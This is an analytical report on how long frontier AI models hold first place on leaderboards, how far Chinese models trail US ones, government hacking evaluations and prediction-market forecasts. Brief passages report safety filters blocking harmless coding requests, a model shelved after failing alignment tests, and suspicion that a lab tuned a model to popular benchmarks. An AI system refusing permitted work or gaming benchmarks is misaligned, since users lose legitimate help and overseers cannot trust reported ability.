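| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 51 (4.1) |
| Kimi K3, tied with GLM-5.3 in September | 27 July | 57 (4.1), 44 (4.3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October update, and GLM-5.3 | by 27 October | about 32 (5) |
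| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 November | 46 (5) |

M3's lead was brief. It was less than a point ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro in MEO Advisors' copy of the ranking from 7 June, and GLM-5.2 came out nine days later. DeepSeek's V4-Pro never led the ranking. In April it was two points behind Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and by the time the finished version tied GLM-5.2 in August (Willison), K3's weights were already out.

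A revision of the Index changed the order at the top, although neither K3 nor GLM-5.3 had changed. The two models had tied at 44 in September, but on version 5 Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.3 among the top two models with released weights and K3 behind them.

The six leads before K3.1 Pro's lasted about 45 days on average, almost the same as the recent average on the ECI. The 45-day average would be lower if GLM-5.1 overtook GLM-5 in April.

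### Dividing the margin by the rate of progress

A simple estimate treats the frontier as rising steadily. If a new leader is *m* points ahead and the frontier gains *g* points a year, competitors should need this long to catch up:

lead ≈ *m* / *g*

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A two-point lead should therefore last 2/14 of a year, or about 52 days.

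For the ten leads from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the formula predicts a mean of 50 days, and the actual mean was 44. A close match was almost guaranteed, because the margins add up to the frontier's total gain, and dividing that gain by the frontier's own growth rate must give roughly the time that passed. A better test of the formula is whether leads with wider margins lasted longer.

| Model | Margin | Predicted days | Actual days |
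|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 | 8 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 72 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 52 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.2 | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.2 | 82 | 47 |

Across all ten leads, the correlation between a lead's margin and how long it lasted is almost exactly zero. The formula's predictions were off by 23 days on average, while guessing 44 days every time would have been off by 13. The 44-day guess relies on hindsight, but guessing two months every time would also have beaten the formula.

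The frontier rises unevenly because it moves only when a lab releases a model. Google's 2.8-point lead with Gemini 3 Pro ended 23 days later with the release of GPT-5.2 Pro, which must already have been well under way. More recently, Fable 5.2 had a five-point lead that should have lasted about four months, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched its ECI score within about a week.

Competitors can also improve faster than the frontier. From May 2023 to February 2024, the best score by a model from outside OpenAI rose from 114.7 (Google's PaLM 2) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus), or about 15 points a year, while GPT-4 stayed at 126.2. An estimate based on the frontier's slow growth would have greatly overstated how long GPT-4 would keep its lead.

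### Counting the releases until one succeeds

The other estimate ignores margins and counts attempts. Say a frontier model comes out every *D* days and each has a chance *p* of taking first place. The first success then comes after 1/*p* releases on average, so:

lead ≈ *D* / *p*

If a flagship is released every 15 days and each has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead, the average lead lasts 45 days. Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index for exactly 45 days, but with very different inputs. The six labs with models above 50 released six flagships in that time, or one every 7.5 days, and only one of the six, Opus 5, took the lead. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, so it can give the correct length even when both are wrong.

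The same ratio explains why many more Chinese releases need not shorten leads on the overall indexes. If three US labs each release a flagship every 90 days, and each release has a two-in-three chance of taking first place, a release comes every 30 days and the average lead is 45 days. If six Chinese labs join on the same cycle with models that have no chance of coming first, releases come every 10 days, but only two in nine take first place, so the average lead is still 45 days.

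Chinese flagship models have had a low, if not quite zero, chance of taking first place. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax launched 28 of them between July 2025 and early December 2026, and none led either index. If each had a one-in-ten chance, all 28 would fail only about 5% of the time. Chinese releases may still affect the lead indirectly, by pushing US labs to launch sooner. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3. But Artificial Analysis had tested Opus 5 before its release, so K3 could have changed the launch date by a few weeks at most. Among open-weight models, Chinese releases do end each other's leads.

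The formula also assumes that every release has the same chance of taking the lead, regardless of who made it or how far ahead the leader is. If that were true, leads would vary a lot. With *D* = 15 and *p* = 1/3, a third would end at the next release and about 9% would last more than 90 days. The ten ECI leads were more regular, at 16 to 61 days, though ten is too few to rule out chance. OpenAI's schedule is a likely reason, since the company replaced its own leading model six times in that period, usually after four to nine weeks. When one company is well ahead, the length of a lead depends more on when that company's next model is ready than on how many competitors are releasing models.

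## How far Chinese models trail US models

At its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 trailed the best US models by about six weeks or about six months, depending on the test and the method. Both estimates come from scaling01 and are reasonable, but they measure slightly different things.

### Two kinds of gap

The gap between Chinese and US models can mean either the time since US models first reached the best Chinese model's current level (the backward-looking gap) or the time Chinese models will need to reach US models' current level (the forward-looking gap). Most published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, because it can be calculated from past scores alone, while the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

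If both countries progress steadily, the two gaps are easy to relate. Let Δ be the US lead in points, and let *g*_US and *g*_CN be the points that each country's models gain in a year:

backward-looking gap ≈ Δ / *g*_US

forward-looking gap ≈ Δ / *g*_CN

With an eight-point lead and gains of 14 points a year, US models were at the present Chinese level about seven months ago. If Chinese models gain only 10 points a year, they will need almost ten months to reach the present US level.

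Real scores rise in steps, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier US one. An analyst can count from the release of the next US model above it, which gives the shortest gap, or from the next one below, which gives the longest. It is also possible to interpolate between the two. The last option is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. For K3, these methods give the following gaps, in months:

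| | Intelligence Index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Next US model above K3 | 1.2 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Next US model below K3 | 1.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Interpolated | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |

On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored about a third of the way from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The point a third of the way between their release dates is 45 days before K3's launch, so interpolation gives a lag of 45 days. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and don't depend on one or two models. But trend lines smooth over sudden improvements, so if K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress, the trend-line estimates of the lag are too high.

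The choice of index affects the gap more than the choice of method does. K3's gap is more than three months longer on the ECI than on the Intelligence Index in every row, mainly because K3 was strong in coding and agent work and weak in mathematics. The ECI gap is also sensitive to small changes in scores. scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3, just above GPT-5.3 Codex at the time, but Epoch AI's later list has GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2. If K3's score stayed the same, it would fall between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and its gap would be 5.3 to 7.1 months.

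### The gap grows between releases

The newest estimate for general ability covers Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when the first closed model with at least the same score went on public sale to when the open-weight model's weights came out. K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

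A backward-looking gap grows by one day every day until a better model comes out, even though K3.1 Pro performs as well as before. The gap also depends on which date counts as the release. Counted from its launch on 23 October, K3.1 Pro trailed by 52 days. K3 trailed by 84 days counted from its launch and 95 from the release of its weights, so by either date Moonshot moved closer to the US frontier between the two models.

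If a lab's models are *L* days behind at launch and *T* days apart, the average gap over time is:

average gap ≈ *L* + *T*/2

A Chinese developer's lag grows each day until its next release. If the lag is 52 days at launch and the next release comes 99 days later, as in Moonshot's latest interval, the average lag is about 100 days. An analyst who averages over the whole year will report almost twice the gap of one who looks only at launch days.

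Raschka's figures measure how far open models trail closed ones, and both the US and China have models of each kind. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. If a closed Chinese model, such as Qwen4-Max, scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the same scale, K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would overstate how far China is behind.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

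Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models on the ECI by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows how long each Moonshot model came after the first US model with a higher score. All scores are from Epoch AI except K3's, which is a preliminary score from scaling01.

| Moonshot model | Launch | First US model above it | Days behind at launch |
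|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | o3 | 204 |
| K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |
| K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 |

Moonshot seems to have cut its lag behind US models by more than two months in less than a year. The last reduction, from K2.6 to K3, is doubtful because GPT-5.3 Codex's later score would put K3 161 days behind, no better than K2.6.

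For 2026, Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months, or eight ECI points, between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. K2.5 and K2.6 were also both at least five months behind when they came out. Epoch AI probably used a looser definition of when an open model matches a closed one to get the four-month average, perhaps one that allows for the margin of error.

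Two government bodies run their own tests. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and hacking. In July, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which it judged similar to the six-month-old GPT-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and returned to the question in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking version of the ECI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

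| Published in 2026 | Source | Chinese model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April preview | Tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | about 6 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | Several benchmarks | 4 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
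| 3 December | Raschka | K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at weights release, 93 days on 3 December |
| 8 December | AISI | K3.1 Pro | Simulated network attacks | 4–5 months |

The last row shows the time from Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to K3.1 Pro's launch in October and to the release of its weights in November.

### Hacking skills

The July estimate from the UK's AISI is based on two kinds of test. The first has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In its internal testing of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

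The second kind is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. A model may also stall halfway because it can't plan over many steps, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next one.

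*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint UK-US test, found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models, both at exploiting flaws in Chrome and in a multi-step network attack. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the attack and K3 got six steps further. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it six and seven times. The assessment gives scores but does not estimate the gap in months.

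Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances in hacking in April, and AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its estimate whether open models would repeat them. K3.1 Pro has now matched much of that progress. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July. K3.1 Pro's lag is therefore roughly twice as long in hacking as on the Progress Index, which fits Moonshot's strength in coding and office work.

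### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek's published results put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used a method similar to the ECI's but simpler, giving each task a difficulty but no slope. It weighted the five fields equally and scored the models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released a day before V4-Pro's preview, scored 1260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

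Critics object that outsiders can't examine all the tests CAISI used. Nearly all of V4-Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from three of those tests. CAISI built two of them, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the third uses ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that their makers have shown to few outsiders.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
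| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Average of the other six tests | 88% | 87% | 92% |

On the other six tests, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's results suggest. The hacking score is less certain because CAISI estimated it from only part of the test.

CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick those on which V4-Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, to rule out a faulty setup. Also in CAISI's favour, three of the other six tests are mathematics competitions on which V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored at least 92%, which leaves little room for a gap to show, and CAISI's private tests are harder to train for.

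The second objection is that CAISI has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips. But it isn't obvious which result would suit the department, since a wide gap suggests that the controls work and a narrow one can justify tightening them. CAISI's later work also doesn't look like an effort to keep the gap wide. It found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2 than for V4-Pro, and it rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. AISI reached the same hacking result, but the two institutes work together, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

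An eight-month lag was probably towards the high end for China as a whole at the time. Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week as V4-Pro's preview and was about five months behind on the ECI. DeepSeek also improved V4-Pro before releasing the finished version in August, so CAISI's figure applies only to the preview.

### Has China caught up?

In 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, called the gap effectively closed. In March, the best US model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted votes.

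K3 was 21 points behind the Arena leader in July and 39 behind in November. A model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of votes, so a typical user comparing two answers would see little difference. But the top rating on the text board rose by only 19 points between mid-July and mid-November, and at that rate gaining 39 points would take about eight months. Stanford's description of the gap as "effectively closed" and CAISI's estimate of eight months can therefore describe nearly the same distance, the first in users' preferences and the second in time.

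The China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk also holds that China has caught up, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the gap at several months. Fedasiuk's view has good support for some kinds of work. K3 ranked first in front-end coding and business workflows when it launched, so a customer who needed only those had no reason to consider it behind.

However, Chinese models have performed unevenly across tasks for some time. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it beat GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored only 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, accepts that K3 narrowed the gap but suspects that Moonshot tuned it to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but K3.1 Pro's later results on new science tests fit this suspicion.

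*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with using any one set of tests to measure the gap over several years, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was designed. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on the mathematics problems of its day, but Cloutier and colleagues say hardly anyone used it for valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By that account, Chinese models made more practical progress in 2026 than the change in their lag, measured in months, suggests. New tests can also reveal that Chinese models trail in skills nobody had measured before.

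### Models that US labs have not released

Estimates based on public scores measure the gap from the date a US lab releases a model, but the lab's own staff may have used it for months before that. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April, although they may not have had the final version. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected partners. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, almost the same as the 160 of Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June. US researchers may therefore have had a model of that strength 105 days before most customers could use one.

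Kimi K2 Thinking came out 204 days, or 6.7 months, after OpenAI released o3. The gap is 10.5 months if counted from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. That is an upper estimate, because OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it.

Counting unreleased models lengthens only some gaps. The gap for K3 depends on how long OpenAI had GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro before releasing them. Mythos Preview doesn't affect it, because that model was well above K3 and doesn't change when US models first reached K3's level. Chinese labs also use their models before launch, and if both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks US labs do more safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

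K3's release date may also have made it look closer to US models than it was. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which is plausible because both companies released those models in the first nine days of September. None of the estimates of the gap, including scaling01's, include the cost of running a model. scaling01 expects the US advantage to look larger once they do, since a country with more and better chips can run more copies of an equally good model.

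From the trend up to July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's ECI score 11 months after its April launch, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after that launch and scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. That index uses a different scale from ECI, so the result doesn't refute the estimate, but it suggests that 11 months was too long.

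### What a month was worth in autumn 2026

US models improved faster than usual in the second half of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was 11.5 points more than Fable 5 scored five months earlier, in June, a rate of 27 points a year. Measured from GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the rate was 22. At these rates, each month of lag corresponds to a gap of about two points, up from about 1.2 at Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year. The exact rate is uncertain because the period is short and Epoch AI updated the scale during it.

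Progress Index scores are consistent with this. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind it. Amazon's Ergo was 84 days behind K3.1 Pro but only 14 points lower. The most recent three months therefore added about twice as many points as the three before. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro's deficit grew from 12 points to 19 in the 13 days before Fable 5.2's release on 9 November.

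Faster US progress can shrink the gap in months even when Chinese models don't narrow the gap in points. In the formula at the start of this section, an eight-point lead equals seven months if US models gain 14 points a year, but only three and a half if they gain 27. Chinese models still need the same amount of time to gain those eight points, because that depends on how fast they improve.

K3.1 Pro's lag of two to three months is among the shortest for any Chinese flagship. It matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If K3.1 Pro also matched it on the ECI, it would trail Fable 5.2 by eight points, the same as the average gap Epoch AI found between open and closed models earlier in the year.

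## What can be forecast from this record

The easiest forecast should be when Chinese models will reach a fixed level of capability, because that depends only on Chinese progress, as long as the scale doesn't change. Forecasting when a Chinese model will first lead an overall index also requires estimating how fast US models will improve. The leader of a given leaderboard on a given date depends mainly on what the labs release in the weeks before it.

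### Betting on the Arena rankings

Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. The two main exchanges with contracts on AI models are Polymarket and Kalshi.

Each contract's rules define "best." Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* used Arena's overall text board at noon Eastern time, without the adjustment for length and formatting. The model with the highest rank won, with ties broken by unrounded score and then by alphabetical order. A January contract, described in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, used the score alone and broke ties alphabetically by company name, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie.

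Because of these rules, the newest or most capable model often doesn't win. Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released on November 17, 2025?*, which also lists prices for other contracts, shows Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% to be the best model on 13 June 2026. Opus 4.6 was four months old by then, and three newer models had already led the Intelligence Index.

Kalshi has a market, settling on 31 December 2026, on which company will lead the coding board of LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten. In August, traders gave Anthropic about a 60% chance, while a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel gave a 9.5% chance that a company without a contract would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. One such company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with a model built on Kimi K3, four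 places above K3. If that model won, the top model would be built on Chinese weights even though no Chinese company held the lead.

### How the favourites did

Prediction-market traders react strongly to new models. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, followed the bets on which company would lead Arena at the end of 2025. When Kalshi opened that market in November 2024, OpenAI was the favourite. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the time of Grok 3, and Google passed 91% after releasing Gemini 3 that November. The odds of a Chinese model taking first place rose above 40% after DeepSeek-R1, but none had done so by late December, when the odds had fallen to about 2%.

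The market for the end of June 2026 shows how much a forecast can improve as the date approaches. The table gives Google's price. The middle figure comes from *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape* (Miller, 2026) and the last from *Will GPT-5 be released on August 9?* (Struct). The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Always guessing 50% gives an error of 0.25.

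| Date | Google's price | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 65% | 0.42 |
| 25 April 2026 | 31.5% | 0.10 |
| June 2026 | about 7% | 0.005 |

The errors are correct only if Google lost, which is almost certain because Anthropic's models led the text board in mid-June and again in mid-July. Anthropic's price in June was 91%. The December traders may have been reasonable, since a 65% favourite should lose about one time in three, but they had to predict the result of several changes of leader, while the June traders had to predict one at most.

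Some launches barely move prediction-market prices. When Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, its chance of leading Arena at the end of the month rose from about 1.5% to 3.5%, 商傳媒 reported. Google was at 70% and Anthropic at 23%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later topped the text leaderboard, but it seems to have joined only in November, too late for that contract.

Traders also bet on release dates. In Polymarket's *Kimi K3 released by…?*, they put the chance of a release by 30 June at 11%, and K3 came out on 16 July. Release dates attract people with private information. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Inside knowledge makes the market price more accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether a jump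 in the price comes from that knowledge or from excitement.

Prediction-market prices for Chinese labs deserve little trust because hardly anyone trades on them. In Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, ByteDance was priced at 15%, Z.ai at 11%, DeepSeek at 10%, Alibaba, Moonshot and Baidu at 9% each, and Meituan at 7%. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one of the seven leading Arena's text board in 2026 would have been 52%. But less than $3,300 had been traded on all seven combined, and nobody had bet on Alibaba. The August contract was even more clearly mispriced before trading began, when the prices of four mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 149%.

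### Published forecasts and the autumn's results

scaling01 published the most detailed projections in July, just after K3's launch. They extend the trends in the Intelligence Index and the ECI, and one set estimates when Chinese models will reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| scaling01's forecast | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index | February 2027 | – |
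| Chinese models pass US models on the Intelligence Index | Late 2027 | – |
| Chinese models pass US models on the ECI | Never, on current trends | – |
| Chinese models reach an ECI of 161 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot reaches 161 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai reaches 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

The Intelligence Index forecasts looked good until version 5 of the index and Claude Fable 5.2 widened Kimi K3.1 Pro's deficit from three points to 19. Closing a three-point gap between July and February would mean gaining roughly five points a year on the leader. At that rate, a 19-point gap would take almost four years to close. No one can settle the forecast on the scale scaling01 used, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced it.

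The forecast that Chinese models will never catch up with US models on the ECI has held so far. Fable 5.2's score of 174 raised the US frontier faster than scaling01's trend, which makes an early crossover less likely. But five months without a crossover are weak support, because no length of time can confirm a forecast of "never".

Chinese models have probably already reached an ECI of 161. K3.1 Pro tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which suggests an ECI of about 166. Subtracting three points, the difference between scaling01's two estimates for K3, still leaves K3.1 Pro at about 163. If that is right, Chinese models reached 161 on 23 October, 66 days before the forecast interval for China as a whole began and 15 days before Moonshot's. The conversion from the Progress Index to ECI is uncertain, particularly because K3.1 Pro is weak in science, so both forecasts were probably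 too late, but this is not established.

### When first place counts as a lead

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, made a broader prediction in October 2025, which Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) summed up as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard". The full wording named LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. The next edition, published on 8 October 2026 (Benaich, *The State of AI Report 2026*, 2026), counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had taken first place on Arena's front-end coding board in July. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) adds that the lead was on one task, "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

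State of AI Report's earlier *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* set a stricter standard. It stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the lead should cover broad capability and survive routine leaderboard updates. K3 meets neither condition, because its lead covered only front-end coding and was gone within four months.

The original wording allows the generous reading, since it specified only "a major leaderboard". But the choice affects the report's record, because this call was one of only two hits among its ten predictions for the year. The report graded five others as partly right and three as misses. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 as hits, or 48%.

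### How one score can move a date by years

A small change in method can move these dates by months. Twelve models set a new Chinese record on the ECI between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, according to Epoch AI's September data. A straight line through their scores rises by 10.7 points a year and reaches 161 on 5 March 2027, two days before scaling01's date. K3 scored three points above that line. Starting from K3's score and using the same rate gives 18 November 2026, more than three months earlier. The first method assumes that K3 was an outlier, while the second assumes that later models will stay as far above the line. One model is too little evidence to choose between them.

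Forecasts for a single lab rest on even less. Moonshot had only five flagships with an ECI by the summer:

| K3's score | Moonshot's gain per year | Moonshot reaches 161 |
|---|---|---|
| 155.5, scaling01's preliminary estimate | 14.1 points | 16 December 2026 |
| 157.3, Epoch AI's September data | 15.5 points | 8 November 2026 |

The other four scores are the same in both rows. Revising one score by 1.8 points moves the date by more than five weeks, and it does far more to the question of who will lead. If one country's models gain *g*_CN points a year and the other's gain *g*_US, a gap of Δ points closes after:

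years to crossover = Δ / (*g*_CN − *g*_US)

The US frontier, as measured by Epoch AI, gained 14.2 points a year. Using the preliminary score for K3, Moonshot's rate is slightly lower than that, so it would never catch up, but using the revised score, it would catch up in just under four years. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, which is close to zero here, so the result depends more on rounding than on China's progress.

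A model's score can also change when the model does not, so a forecast tied to a named model is safer than one tied to a number. scaling01 listed Claude Fable 5 at 160 in July, and Epoch AI had it at 162.5 by September. If Mythos Preview's equivalent score rose by as much, a forecast for "161" and a forecast for "as good as Mythos Preview" would now differ by about 2.5 points, or nearly three months of Chinese progress at 10.7 points a year.

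### Breaks in trend

Even a trend that fits past scores well gives poor forecasts when the rate of progress changes. Before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI frontier rose by about six points a year. Continuing that trend gave a forecast of 134 for December 2024, with a 90% range that ended at 139, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month. The older trend would not have reached that score until the spring of 2026. scaling01 sees another possible break in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 brought a large improvement in agent work.

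Fable 5.2 may mark another break from the trend. Epoch AI's trend predicted that a new leader on 9 November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. One result in 20 should land above such a range by chance, so this result alone would be weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-tie a week later makes luck a less likely explanation. However, Epoch AI updated the scale that autumn, which could account for part of the rise.

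Faster progress at the US frontier delays a Chinese lead, but it doesn't necessarily delay Chinese models in reaching a fixed level of capability. It might even help them reach that level sooner, since Chinese labs learn from US models. K3.1 Pro reached its level early in the same autumn that US models pulled further ahead.

### Delays, suspensions and waiting periods

Forecasts based on trend lines also depend on labs releasing their models when they are ready. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after launch because of US export controls, according to 商傳媒. It restored the model on 1 July with new safety filters, which also blocked some harmless coding requests. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 of the 45 days it led the Intelligence Index. Traders had no trend to extrapolate for a government decision, but Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released on November 25, 2025?*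 shows that they gave the model a 78% chance of returning for US customers by 1 July, the day it returned.

Labs also hold back their own models. Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it missed internal performance targets, 商傳媒 reported. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. A forecast based on OpenAI's usual four to nine weeks between record-setting models would have been wrong, for a reason no benchmark could have shown.

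In July, scaling01 suspected that such restraint explained much of K3's apparent success, and expected talk of China catching up to end once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models came out in September, and the Chinese deficit on the Intelligence Index grew to nine points. Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro had cut it to three. scaling01 was right about the size of the US advance but overestimated how long its effect would last.

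Rules could make delays routine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. No such rule is law, and it would apply between generations rather than to every update. If a generation takes a year and the wait adds its full length to that, US progress would slow from 14 points a year to between 11 and 12, close to the Chinese rate since R1. The gap would stop growing if Chinese labs kept their pace, but they might slow down too because they would have fewer new US models to learn from.

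### A worked forecast

A forecast can be checked later only if it states which version counts and how it treats ties, restricted previews and models built on someone else's weights, all of which caused problems above.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a model from a Chinese developer take first place? |
| Board and version | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, version 5, including minor corrections to it |
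| Period | 5 December 2026 to 31 March 2027 |
| What counts | The highest overall score, alone, for at least one day |
| What doesn't count | Ties, models open only to selected users, and models that companies outside China build on Chinese weights |
| If a new version replaces version 5 | The question closes with the last version 5 ranking |

The base rate comes from the 28 flagships that the five labs in the release table have launched since July 2025. None led the Index, but that doesn't make the chance zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next flagship a chance of 1 in 30. For *n* further flagships, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

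P = *n* / (*n* + 29)

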